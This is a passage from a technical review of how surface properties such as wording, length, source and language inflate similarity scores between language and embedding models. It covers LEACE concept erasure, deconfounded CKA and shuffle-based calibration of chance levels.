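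| Change to sentence $j$ in the second model | RSA at the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | 0.44 |
| Same words in scrambled order | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in shuffled order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing removed very little of the agreement, so exact wording can't account for most of it at this depth. In the first layer, by contrast, scrambled sentences scored nearly as high as intact ones and higher than paraphrases, which again suggests that agreement in early layers mainly reflects which words are present.

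Other results from the same study weaken the case that meaning explains the rest of the agreement. Reversing who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the RSA score. Wu and Khosla conclude that agreement on such inputs rests largely on shared words. Adding or removing a negation, however, lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18.

Another experiment used groups of 50 sentences that all expressed the same meaning in different ways. RSA between models averaged 0.50 within such a group, compared with 0.48 across sentences with different meanings. The similarity within a group can only have come from wording, structure, length or slight differences in meaning. Lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor grammar, still gave 0.31 when both models received the same lists, and ordinary sentences with one word replaced gave about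 0.48 in the same experiment.

Models' activations can still agree after the surface of the texts changes, and they can also agree on surface differences between texts with the same meaning. Both findings can hold because models may share representations of meaning and of surface. The 0.03 difference between 0.47 and 0.44 is therefore not the total contribution of surface properties.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts related by topic clustered robustly in three of four models, but synonyms that look different on the page did so in only one. The paper considers this more consistent with shared patterns of which words occur together than with a uniformly deeper agreement on meaning.

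### Models that know only one language

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language. Nine of these models, from the Goldfish family, have the same architecture but separate vocabularies and training texts. Each processed the same sentences translated into its own language. The researchers averaged each model's activations over tokens, giving later tokens more weight.

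At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 across the 36 pairs of languages on a standard set of translations, compared with 0.17 for the shuffled baseline. CKA was 0.64 even for Chinese and Arabic. Five larger models from different research groups, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 0.71, compared with a shuffled baseline of 0.18.

A surface feature could still explain these scores. As calculated earlier, one shared direction with less than a quarter of the variance can produce a CKA of 0.90. Sentence length might provide such a direction because, in any language, the average activation over a long sentence tends to lie closer to the overall mean than the average over a short one.

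Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation from one Goldfish model's activations to another's on 80% of about 5,000 translated sentence pairs, then used it to search for the translations of the remaining sentences. The correct translation ranked first 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Matching length is a less likely explanation here than in the previous test because length could hardly single out one sentence among roughly a thousand, although names and numbers could help. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026), which used TED talks in ten languages and a separate model for each language, also found that direct matching almost always failed and that a fitted rotation improved it substantially.

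In their last experiment, Zhou and colleagues moved activations from the English model to the German model. While the German model processed a prompt for a country's capital, they replaced its activations at the country's name with the English model's rotated activations for a different country. This made the second country's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with about half for random replacements and 98% for replacements from the German model itself.

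Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded 66% to 85% of the time. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the starting layer separately for each language to maximise the effect. Still, length and punctuation can't determine which capital becomes more likely. This is the best evidence here that separately trained models share usable information about the world, at least about countries and a few other kinds of fact.

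### What a translation still shares with the original

As with the translated books, translated sentences keep their relative length, names and much of their punctuation. They also keep their numbers and often the order of their parts. In *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the English and Chinese versions of the causal sentences follow the same template, with matching connecting words and three clauses in the same order. Similar activations for these pairs could therefore reflect the template as well as a shared understanding of cause and effect.

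A shuffled baseline doesn't solve this problem, because random re-pairing breaks the match in length, names and numbers as well as the match in meaning. The gap between matched and shuffled scores therefore doesn't isolate the correspondence in meaning, though Zhou and colleagues say it does. Shuffling only among sentences of equal length would be a better test, since it would preserve the match in length while breaking the match in meaning.

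The studies control for different parts of the objection:

| Study | Two different models? | Main surface controls | What the versions may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | No | No shared word tokens; check on differences in token count | Word order, punctuation, numbers |
| Acevedo, Laio and Baroni | No | No proper nouns; short sentences; limited word overlap in paraphrases | Some words, punctuation |
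| Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues | In some tests | Final punctuation removed; restricted length | Names, numbers, order |
| Wu and Khosla | Yes | Paraphrased wording | Some words, length |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Separate vocabularies; different scripts in some pairs | Names, numbers, length, punctuation |

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* reports the strictest control, in which two small models were trained separately on artificial languages. The languages had no symbols in common and every sentence had 16 symbols, so neither shared names nor sentence length could produce a match. The languages shared only their higher-level rules, which determine how a sentence divides into parts. The models' neighbour lists still matched best in the middle layers, and the match grew stronger when the languages shared more rules. The parts came in the same order in both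 languages, so order may also have contributed to the match. The experiment shows that hidden structure can produce agreement without shared symbols, but it doesn't measure how much of the agreement between commercial models arises this way.

Translation would be a poor control for boilerplate in whole web pages. If several English pages end with "Follow us on Twitter", faithful German translations all end with the German equivalent, so the pages would form the same group in both languages.

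## Mixed text collections: clustering by source, language and length

Language is a surface property that splits a collection of English pages and their German translations in two. Many real collections are mixed in similar ways because researchers assemble them from several archives, websites or languages. Fan and colleagues studied how such pooling affects the distances between texts in ten embedding models. They looked at each model separately, so their results show which properties dominate a model's geometry, but not how similar the models are to one another.

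In their opening example, they pooled 5,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress with 5,000 tweets by senators. They then ran k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own average. Some clusters were mostly bills and others mostly tweets, although both deal with the same political questions.

To measure the effect, they used bills, executive orders and newspaper articles that other researchers had already sorted into 21 topics, such as education. They grouped the documents into 21 clusters and computed purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. On 2,613 bills and newspaper articles, purity was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the model. Random clusters would score a little under 0.1. If about half the clusters contained only bills and the rest only articles, purity would be only about 0.5 even with perfect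 sorting by topic within each half, because the 21 topics of each source would have to fit into 10 or 11 clusters.

Language can have an even clearer effect. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions have summaries in German, French and Italian, so texts in different languages can have the same content. When Fan and colleagues plotted the German and French summaries, the first principal component separated the two languages almost exactly.

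How developers train embedding models may explain part of this. Training pulls pairs of related texts together and pushes each pair away from the other texts in the same batch. Developers often draw a whole batch from one source, so training rarely compares texts from different sources, which can then end up in different regions of the space.

### How LEACE removes a label

If the researcher knows each text's source or language, concept erasure can remove much of its influence. Fan and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It changes each activation $x$ into a new activation $r(x)$ so that no number in the new activations has any covariance with the label:

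$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X),Z)=0$$

Here $Z$ encodes the label as one number per source, 1 for the text's own source and 0 for the rest. For the $i$-th number in the activation and source $j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=P(Z_j=1)\,\bigl(E[X_i\mid Z_j=1]-E[X_i]\bigr)$$

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when every source has the same average activation as the whole collection. When it is zero, a linear classifier can't use the activations to tell the sources apart, because its average score for a source is the score of that source's average activation, which is the same for all sources. Belrose and colleagues prove that under any convex loss, including the usual ones, such a classifier can't beat one that ignores the activation.

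Many transformations meet this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all linear transformations with a constant shift. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the overall average $\mu$ from each activation, then rescale the activations with a matrix $W$ so that they vary equally in all directions. This is called whitening.
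2. Find the directions in the whitened space that covary with the label. There are at most as many as the number of sources minus one.
3. Project each whitened activation onto these directions, which gives the part that is linearly related to the label.
4. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original activation.

In a single formula, with $P$ for the projection and $W^{+}$ for the matrix that undoes the whitening,

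$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu)$$

With two sources, this simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two sources' averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each text moves parallel to the line between the two averages, and it moves further the more clearly a linear classifier would assign it to one source.

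### What erasure gains

Fan and colleagues clustered the texts again after erasure. They also ran a search test in which each document had one counterpart about the same court case, from another source or in another language. Recall@1 is the share of documents whose counterpart is their nearest neighbour.

| Texts | Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | Purity | GIST-small | 0.38 | 0.55 |
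| Bills and newspapers | Purity | E5-large | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | Purity | E5-small | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| US Supreme Court summaries from LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Recall@1 | E5-small | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Swiss summaries, German and Italian | Recall@1 | E5-large | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Swiss summaries, German and Italian | Recall@1 | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Swiss summaries, French and Italian | Recall@1 | E5-large | 0.83 | 0.98 |

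Erasure only removes information, so the increase from 0.18 to 0.83 means that E5-large must already have represented which German and Italian summaries belonged together, but language had mostly determined the distances. MiniLM's tiny gain suggests that it had little such information for erasure to uncover.

Across the search tests, erasure tended to help more when the first principal component accounted for more of the variance. That share correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. Deleting the component was less reliable than erasure and sometimes made the search worse than no correction. When Fan and colleagues applied the same deletion to unrelated legal search tasks, it badly damaged performance, whereas LEACE left performance almost unchanged.

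LEACE needs a label for every text and enough texts per label. Erasing the outlet didn't improve the search on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. Random web pages would be even harder. If 2,048 pages came from 1,000 websites, LEACE could remove up to 999 directions, about half of the directions in which 2,048 activations can vary.

### When source and content go together

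Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can distort the content part of the activations if content is correlated with source. An invented example shows how serious this can be. Each text has two coordinates, one for source (1 for a bill, −1 for a newspaper article) and one for topic (1 for health, −1 for defence). Most bills are about health, and most articles are about defence.

| Text | Share of collection | Source, topic before | Source, topic after LEACE |
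|---|---|---|---|
| Health bill | 40% | 1, 1 | 0, 0.4 |
| Defence bill | 10% | 1, −1 | 0, −1.6 |
| Health article | 10% | −1, 1 | 0, 1.6 |
| Defence article | 40% | −1, −1 | 0, −0.4 |

Before erasure, a health bill was 2 away from a health article and 2.8 away from a defence article. After erasure, these distances are 1.2 and 0.8, so the health bill is now closer to the defence article. LEACE removed the source completely, but it also subtracted the part of the topic that the source predicts. If both topics were equally common in both sources, the topic coordinates would not have changed.

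Web pages are often like this example, since a sports site publishes mostly sport. If erasing information about the website from the activations makes those of texts on the same subject less similar, the researcher can't tell how much of the original similarity came from the page template and how much from the subject. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a 2026 paper on concept erasure, describes a variant called SPLINCE that removes the linear trace of the source but preserves the activations' covariance with a second label. It could preserve information about the topic, but only if the researcher also has topic labels.

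### Finding the source without labels

Often nobody has recorded the property that matters. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested whether the geometry alone can reveal it. They used six collections and compared LEACE with the true labels against three methods that don't use them:

- deleting the first principal component;
- running k-means and giving LEACE the cluster numbers as if they were source labels;
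- training a sparse autoencoder on the activations, selecting the 32 features most closely related to the k-means clusters, and using LEACE to erase the directions that belong to them.

The researchers fitted each method on one part of a collection and tested it on the rest. They then trained a new linear classifier to recover each text's source or language. The table gives the classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random text from a given source higher than a random text from another source. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

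| Collection and model | Untouched | First component deleted | k-means labels | Sparse autoencoder | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, 3 languages, E5-small | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Swiss laws, 3 languages, E5-small | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Bills and tweets, E5-small | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| News articles, 4 languages, E5-small | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
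| Bills, orders and newspapers, E5-small | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, 3 sources, E5-small | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, 3 sources, MiniLM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Even the true labels don't bring the AUC down to 0.5, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the texts used to fit it.

On the two Swiss collections, k-means did as well as the true labels because its clusters corresponded to the languages, which gave LEACE practically the same labels. The search results also matched. For the court summaries, the counterpart was among the ten nearest neighbours 97% of the time with either set of labels, up from 49% without erasure.

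Deleting only the first component worked much less well there, because separating three languages takes two directions. Deleting the second component too lowered the AUC for the court summaries from 0.91 to 0.63 and raised search success from 90% to 97%.

Clustering failed in a different way on MiniLM's activations for the Supreme Court summaries. In a version with only two sources, k-means found the correct number of clusters, but they had almost nothing to do with the source. The first component contained only 5% of the linear source information, compared with 98% in E5-small. A linear classifier could still recover the source almost perfectly from MiniLM's activations, so the model did represent it. Methods that detect dominant structure missed the source because it didn't dominate the geometry of the activations.

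The sparse autoencoder removed more source information than k-means in the harder cases, perhaps only because it changed the activations more. When Kiepura and colleagues deleted enough principal components to change the activations by as much, usually around 20, even less source information remained. Removing more also had a drawback. On the bills, orders and newspapers, topic purity rose only from 0.24 without erasure to 0.26 with the sparse autoencoder, compared with 0.32 with k-means labels and 0.35 with the true labels.

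These tests don't address the distortion in the health and defence example. In the collection of bills, orders and newspapers, the researchers kept at most 64 documents per topic from each source, which makes topic and source nearly independent. Fan and colleagues' version is almost the same size and probably has the same balance. In the Swiss collections, every text exists in all three languages. Kiepura and colleagues say they did not investigate correlations between source and content.

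### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can often still recover the label after LEACE. On the Swiss court summaries, LEACE with the true labels lowered the linear classifier's AUC to 0.58, but a small neural network still reached 0.92. For the Supreme Court summaries in E5-small, the figures were 0.62 and 0.88.

*MANCE* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear erasure method, explains one reason for this. LEACE gives all sources the same average but doesn't equalise how their texts spread around it. Suppose German texts vary mainly from left to right and French texts mainly up and down, around the same centre. No straight line separates the two groups, but a German text far from the centre still has mostly German neighbours.

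This matters for similarity scores based on neighbour lists, because such lists don't depend on a linear classifier. If two models' neighbour lists still agree after a researcher erases the source, the source may still have contributed to the agreement. The remaining traces did little harm to the search in the Swiss summaries, since nearly all counterparts were among the ten nearest neighbours. Kiepura and colleagues don't establish when such traces matter.

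### Length under mean pooling

Length is harder to handle than source because it has no natural categories and affects every text. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) show that length alone can change the cosine similarity between mean-pooled activations.

Their argument starts from the fact that the token activations in a layer tend to point in a common direction, a property called anisotropy. They model each token's activation as a shared vector plus independent noise,

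$$h_t=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_t$$

where each of the $d$ numbers in $\varepsilon_t$ averages zero and has variance 1. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged but shrinks the noise, whose expected squared length falls from $\sigma^2 d$ to $\sigma^2 d/n$. For two texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the noise terms in the dot product average out to zero, which leaves $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The squared lengths of the two vectors are about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2d/m$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2d/n$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

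$$E[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

which rises with both $m$ and $n$, whatever the texts are about.

Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors, without any language model, using values that make $\rho$ about 41. The formula then gives an expected similarity of 0.33 for two 20-token texts, 0.56 for a 20-token text and an 800-token text, and 0.95 for two 800-token texts.

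A short text is closer to the long texts than to other short texts, so texts don't group by length. The longest texts would be hubs, appearing in nearly every text's neighbour list, and hubs raise the mutual k-NN score when two models share them.

The effect on real text should be weaker. The tokens of an article on ice climbing share a subject, so they are not independent draws, and their average approaches a point specific to the article instead of the common $\mu$. Subtracting the overall average activation from every text's vector also removes $\mu$, and therefore the effect in the formula. The size of the effect also depends on $\rho$. If the shared direction is much stronger than the noise, all similarities are close to 1 and length barely affects them. Mitra and Kumar say stronger anisotropy makes the effect larger, but this doesn't follow from their formula in that range.

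Mitra and Kumar then looked for the effect in four language models for code, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had found that these models' activations for other programming languages are close to those for Python. For each problem, they measured how much closer the other languages' solutions were to the Python solution than to one another. The ratio of token counts between the shortest and longest solutions accounted for 52% to 75% of the variation in this measure. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens in common added very little.

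They conclude that Python looks central because its solutions are short. But according to the formula, a short text has lower expected similarity to everything else, so Python's brevity should make it look less central. The formula does fit the direction of the correlation, in which Python looks closest to the other languages on problems whose solutions are similar in length.

The researchers also compared English sentences with their translations in Mistral-7B:

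| Sentence pairs | Variation explained by length ratio ($R^2$), mean-pooled cosine | The same, CKA on shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English–French (442) | 0.23 | under 0.001 |
| English–German (428) | 0.33 | 0.006 |

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA for this reason, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. They computed CKA within each pair of sentences, using only tokens that appear in both, such as names and numbers. It averaged 0.9997, which left almost no variation for length to explain. The 0.23 may also not be entirely an artefact, because a translation much longer or shorter than the original may also be looser. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens before averaging would be a cleaner test.

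### A parallel in tissue images

Pathology images are a close parallel, and they are better labelled than most text collections. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves visible but medically irrelevant differences in the images. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, gave ten models 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. Among each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, they divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. The ratio was below 1 in nine of the ten models, so neighbours shared the centre more often than the cancer type. In the tenth, Virchow2, the ratio was 1.2.

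The centre a patch came from also influenced classification errors. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. In the model Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the patch more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) found similar clustering by slide when seven models processed patches from nine slides of prostate tissue. Between 55% and 64% of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from the same slide, compared with 11% expected by chance. But each slide came from a different patient, so biological differences between patients could explain some of the clustering.

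*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem in all 20 models tested, though to varying degrees. The hospital could be predicted from the models' activations with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training to counter differences in staining and scanning made every tested model's neighbours depend less on the hospital, with little loss in how well they matched by tissue class.

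### From embedding models to language models

Most of the text results above come from models trained to place similar texts close together. The Llama and Gemma models that Wolfram and Schein compared were instead trained to predict the next token. Training batches drawn from one source can't explain clustering in these models, and nobody has shown that 0.18 or 0.83 is typical of their layers.

Some older evidence comes from models without this kind of training. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and clustered sentences from several domains. Clusters from BERT's standard version matched the domains with a purity of 85% to 88%, while random clusters scored 15% to 18%. GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next token, scored between 38% and 85%, depending on the number of clusters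 and on whether they first reduced the activations to their leading components. So raw activations can cluster by origin too, but how clearly depends heavily on the method. A domain also combines subject, vocabulary and style, so this is weaker evidence about surface properties than the Swiss summaries.

### Checks for a single model

Researchers can adapt these methods to test whether a surface property dominates a layer. Results for one layer may not hold for another, so the checks are worth repeating at several depths, as *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains* (2021) does with clusters at every layer of two models.

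1. Read the neighbours. Take a few dozen random texts and read their nearest neighbours in full, including the endings. This can reveal a property that nobody thought to record.

2. Count how often neighbours share a label, such as website or language, and compare the result with chance. For a page from a website with 50 pages in a collection of 2,048, chance is 49/2,047, or 2.4%. Shuffling the labels many times while keeping the neighbour lists fixed shows how far the count could vary by luck. If topic labels exist too, one can use the index in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), adapted here to text:

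$$\frac{\text{same topic, other source}}{\text{same topic, other source}+\text{other topic, same source}}$$

It ignores neighbours that share both topic and source, because they can't show which of the two matters. For length, one can instead count how many neighbour lists each text appears in and check whether the longest texts appear in the most.

3. Cluster the activations and compare the clusters with the metadata. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, so it's better to add the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. A close match isn't always a fault. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) counts clustering by source as a strength in a model that helps developers select training text.

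4. Inspect the leading principal components. Note how much variance each explains, and read the texts at both ends. With three or more sources, look at several components together, because the first may separate only some of them.

5. Train a classifier to predict the label, and test it on texts that it hasn't seen. Keep versions of the same document together, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising the document. Try a nonlinear classifier as well as a linear one. A classifier that fails is some evidence that the property is absent, but a classifier can also succeed when the property doesn't dominate, as with MiniLM and the Supreme Court summaries.

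## Statistical corrections of similarity scores

All of these checks apply to one model at a time. To measure how much a surface property adds to a score between two models, a researcher can subtract the property's effect from both models' tables of similarities, or work out what score the property would produce on its own. A more common correction compares the score with chance, which removes distortions due to the models' size but does not remove agreement on boilerplate.

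### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, introduced the subtraction for image networks. Pictures with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of a network, even if its weights are random. Two networks can therefore agree on which pictures are alike without having learned anything in common. The confounder here is the similarity of the inputs, and the correction removes it as follows:

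1. Fill a table $K_0$ with the similarities between all pairs of inputs, in this case pictures compared by their pixels.
2. Fill a table for each network with the similarities between its activations. Call these $K_1$ and $K_2$.
3. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that fits each network's table best, and subtract it.
4. Compute the similarity score from what is left of the two tables.

Step 3 is a regression in which every pair of pictures is one observation. For network $m$,

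$$K_m'=K_m-\hat\alpha_m K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha_m=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{0,ij}\,K_{m,ij}}{\sum_{i,j}K_{0,ij}^2}$$

For RSA, the tables contain distances instead of similarities. For CKA, the subtraction can leave a table that no set of activations could produce, so after step 3 Cui and colleagues replace it with a nearby table that activations could produce.

If one skips this repair and centres all the tables first, the corrected CKA follows from three ordinary CKA scores:

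$$c_{12}'=\frac{c_{12}-c_{10}\,c_{20}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{10}^2)(1-c_{20}^2)}}$$

Here $c_{12}$ compares the two networks with each other, and $c_{10}$ and $c_{20}$ compare each network with the inputs. Statisticians use the same formula for partial correlations.

The two invented models that share only a surface direction have a CKA of 0.90. If $K_0$ records only the surface property, each model's CKA with $K_0$ is 0.949. The product of these two scores is also 0.90, so the corrected CKA is zero. The correction can also raise a score. The two invented models that share all their content score only 0.10 because their surface directions differ. Subtracting both surface properties from both tables would raise their CKA to 1.

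Cui and colleagues' main illustration uses the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 small photographs. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained network. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a copy trained further on similar photographs. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72, the order one would expect.

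The formula may explain why the order reversed. If we ignore the repair, the corrected scores are about what the formula would give if each random network had a CKA of 0.991 with the pixels and each trained network had 0.906. The corrected score is also sensitive to small changes in CKA when the inputs explain nearly everything. With 0.993 in place of 0.991, the random networks would score 0.28 instead of 0.44.

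A larger test by Cui and colleagues is more convincing. They trained 50 networks from scratch on small photographs and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet, a different collection. They then checked whether each pair's score was clearly above the scores between random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, this was true of either none of the pairs or 28% of them with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. With corrected CKA, it was true of every pair.

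From the fifth block on, however, neither version recognised more than 4%. The networks may really differ there, since they learned from different kinds of pictures. Or the effect of the pixels may no longer simply add to everything else after so many layers, in which case subtraction can't isolate it. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the pixels. This helped against one type of random network and hurt slightly against the other, but it also discards whatever the earlier layers computed.

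The weakness in deeper layers matters for web text because the Twitter endings appeared a third of the way through one model's layers and halfway through the other's.

Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on text, using copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, each trained further on sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected a copy to differ more from the original if its language was easier to tell apart from English. The rank correlation between CKA and this expected order was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. The change is large, but it comes from only four languages and copies of a single model. The paper also doesn't define the similarity of two input sentences, which is the hardest part of applying the method to text.

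### Choosing an input similarity for text

Pixels offer an obvious way to compare two pictures. For texts, the researcher has to decide which properties to put in the table. Several can go in at once:

$$K_m=\alpha_m E+\beta_m W+\gamma_m L+K_m'$$

where $E$ represents shared endings, $W$ shared words and $L$ length.

When activations are read at the last token, a text's ending is the natural feature to correct for, but endings are hard to match. Comparing only the last tokens would be too coarse, because many unrelated texts end with a full stop. Requiring the last ten words to be identical would be too strict, because it would separate texts that end by inviting readers to follow different people on Twitter. Labelling each text by its type of ending would work better.

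Suppose 50 pages share a closing line that adds 0.3 to the dot product between any two of them. Let $E$ be 1 for every pair of these pages and 0 for every other pair, leaving out each page's comparison with itself. If the pages' content is otherwise unrelated, the regression gives a coefficient of about 0.3, and the subtraction leaves only the content. One could then make neighbour lists from the corrected tables, although Cui and colleagues tested only CKA and RSA. With several closing lines, a single coefficient would fit only their average effect and would remove too little for some lines and too much for others.

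Correcting for word overlap is riskier, since pages on the same subject share words. Wu and Khosla found a correlation of about 0.53 between two models' distances on web text. If a table of word overlap correlated at 0.6 (an invented figure) with each model's distances, the corrected correlation would be about 0.27, but nobody could tell how much of the drop came from shared wording and how much from shared subject. Erasing a source correlated with topic causes the same problem.

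For mean pooling, Mitra and Kumar derived a higher expected similarity for two long texts than for two short ones, even when the texts in each pair are equally long. A table of differences in length, the obvious choice, would miss this effect. A table that captures it would have to depend on both lengths, not just their difference.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, adjusted for length and word overlap when studying a related question, whether a model represents grammaticality in general or each rule of grammar separately. They tested 25 models on 40 sets of English sentences, each about one grammatical contrast, such as verb agreement. For each model and set, they found the direction from the average activation of the ungrammatical sentences to that of the grammatical ones, then used it to classify the sentences in every set.

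A direction found with one set of sentences could work on a set about a different rule because it reflects grammaticality in general, or because the two sets contain similar sentences. Li and Kim therefore regressed the accuracy for each pair of sets on the difference between their distributions of sentence length, the share of words they have in common, and the cosine similarity of their activations. All three were related to accuracy, but with their contributions removed, accuracy was still well above that of classifiers fitted to shuffled labels.

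This test is demanding because it includes the similarity of activations, which might itself partly reflect grammar. But the study only covers transfer between sets of sentences within one model, so it doesn't show that the same adjustment would work for a score that compares models.

Li and Kim's treatment of the last token is closer to the problem with web pages. They took the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence and subtracted the average over all sentences with the same mark, so that a classifier can't succeed by telling full stops from question marks. Doing the same for pages that share a closing line would give every such group the same average activation, as LEACE does for sources. It would also remove information about any subject that the pages in a group share, and a page with a unique closing line would have an activation of zero.

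Li and Kim also used a control that doesn't assume effects are additive. Models usually assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences, so a classifier might pick up probability instead of grammar. They therefore fitted some classifiers only to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual relationship. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. An equivalent for web text would be a comparison set in which pages on the same subject always have different endings.

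### Chance levels and model size

Subtracting a surface property requires knowing which property to subtract. Correcting for chance doesn't, which is part of its appeal.

For mutual k-NN, the chance level is $k/(N-1)$, but for CKA it grows with the models' width, meaning the length of their activation vectors. The derivation in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* implies that two unrelated sets of random vectors, each varying equally in $d$ directions, have an expected CKA of about $d/(N+d)$. With 1,024 texts this gives:

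| Directions | Chance CKA | Chance mutual k-NN, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. A table of their dot products has large numbers on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else, so any two such tables look alike. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so their chance levels are lower than those of random vectors. The effect probably still contributed to the score of 0.99 for the random ResNets, because Cui and colleagues used only 20 photographs.

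An unbiased version of CKA sets the diagonals to zero and makes two smaller adjustments, so that unrelated activations score about zero on average.

Depth inflates scores when researchers report only the best pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. The more pairs there are, the higher the best of them will be by luck. If chance scores have a mean of $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs of layers is at most

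$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. This grows slowly, and its size depends mainly on $\sigma$. For mutual k-NN it hardly matters in a large comparison set. With Wolfram and Schein's figures, a chance level of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, the best of 2,560 unrelated pairs of layers would score below 0.007 on average.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Instead of relying on formulas, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* estimates the chance level for each pair of models with a shuffled baseline. The procedure works for any score:

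1. Compute the score with the texts correctly paired. If the result to be reported is the maximum over all pairs of layers, compute that maximum.
2. Re-pair the texts at random by shuffling their order in one model. Use the same shuffle for all its layers, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair.
3. Do this $K$ times, for example 200.
4. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together, and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
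5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.82 becomes 0.10 if the threshold is 0.80, and 0.81 if the threshold is 0.05. The p-value is the share of the $K+1$ scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. With 500 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.

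Step 2 has to include the search over layers. In tests on random data, the researchers found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still produced scores that grew with depth. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this growth. The calculation takes little compute for neighbour lists and CKA, because a shuffle changes which texts are paired but leaves the similarities within each model unchanged.

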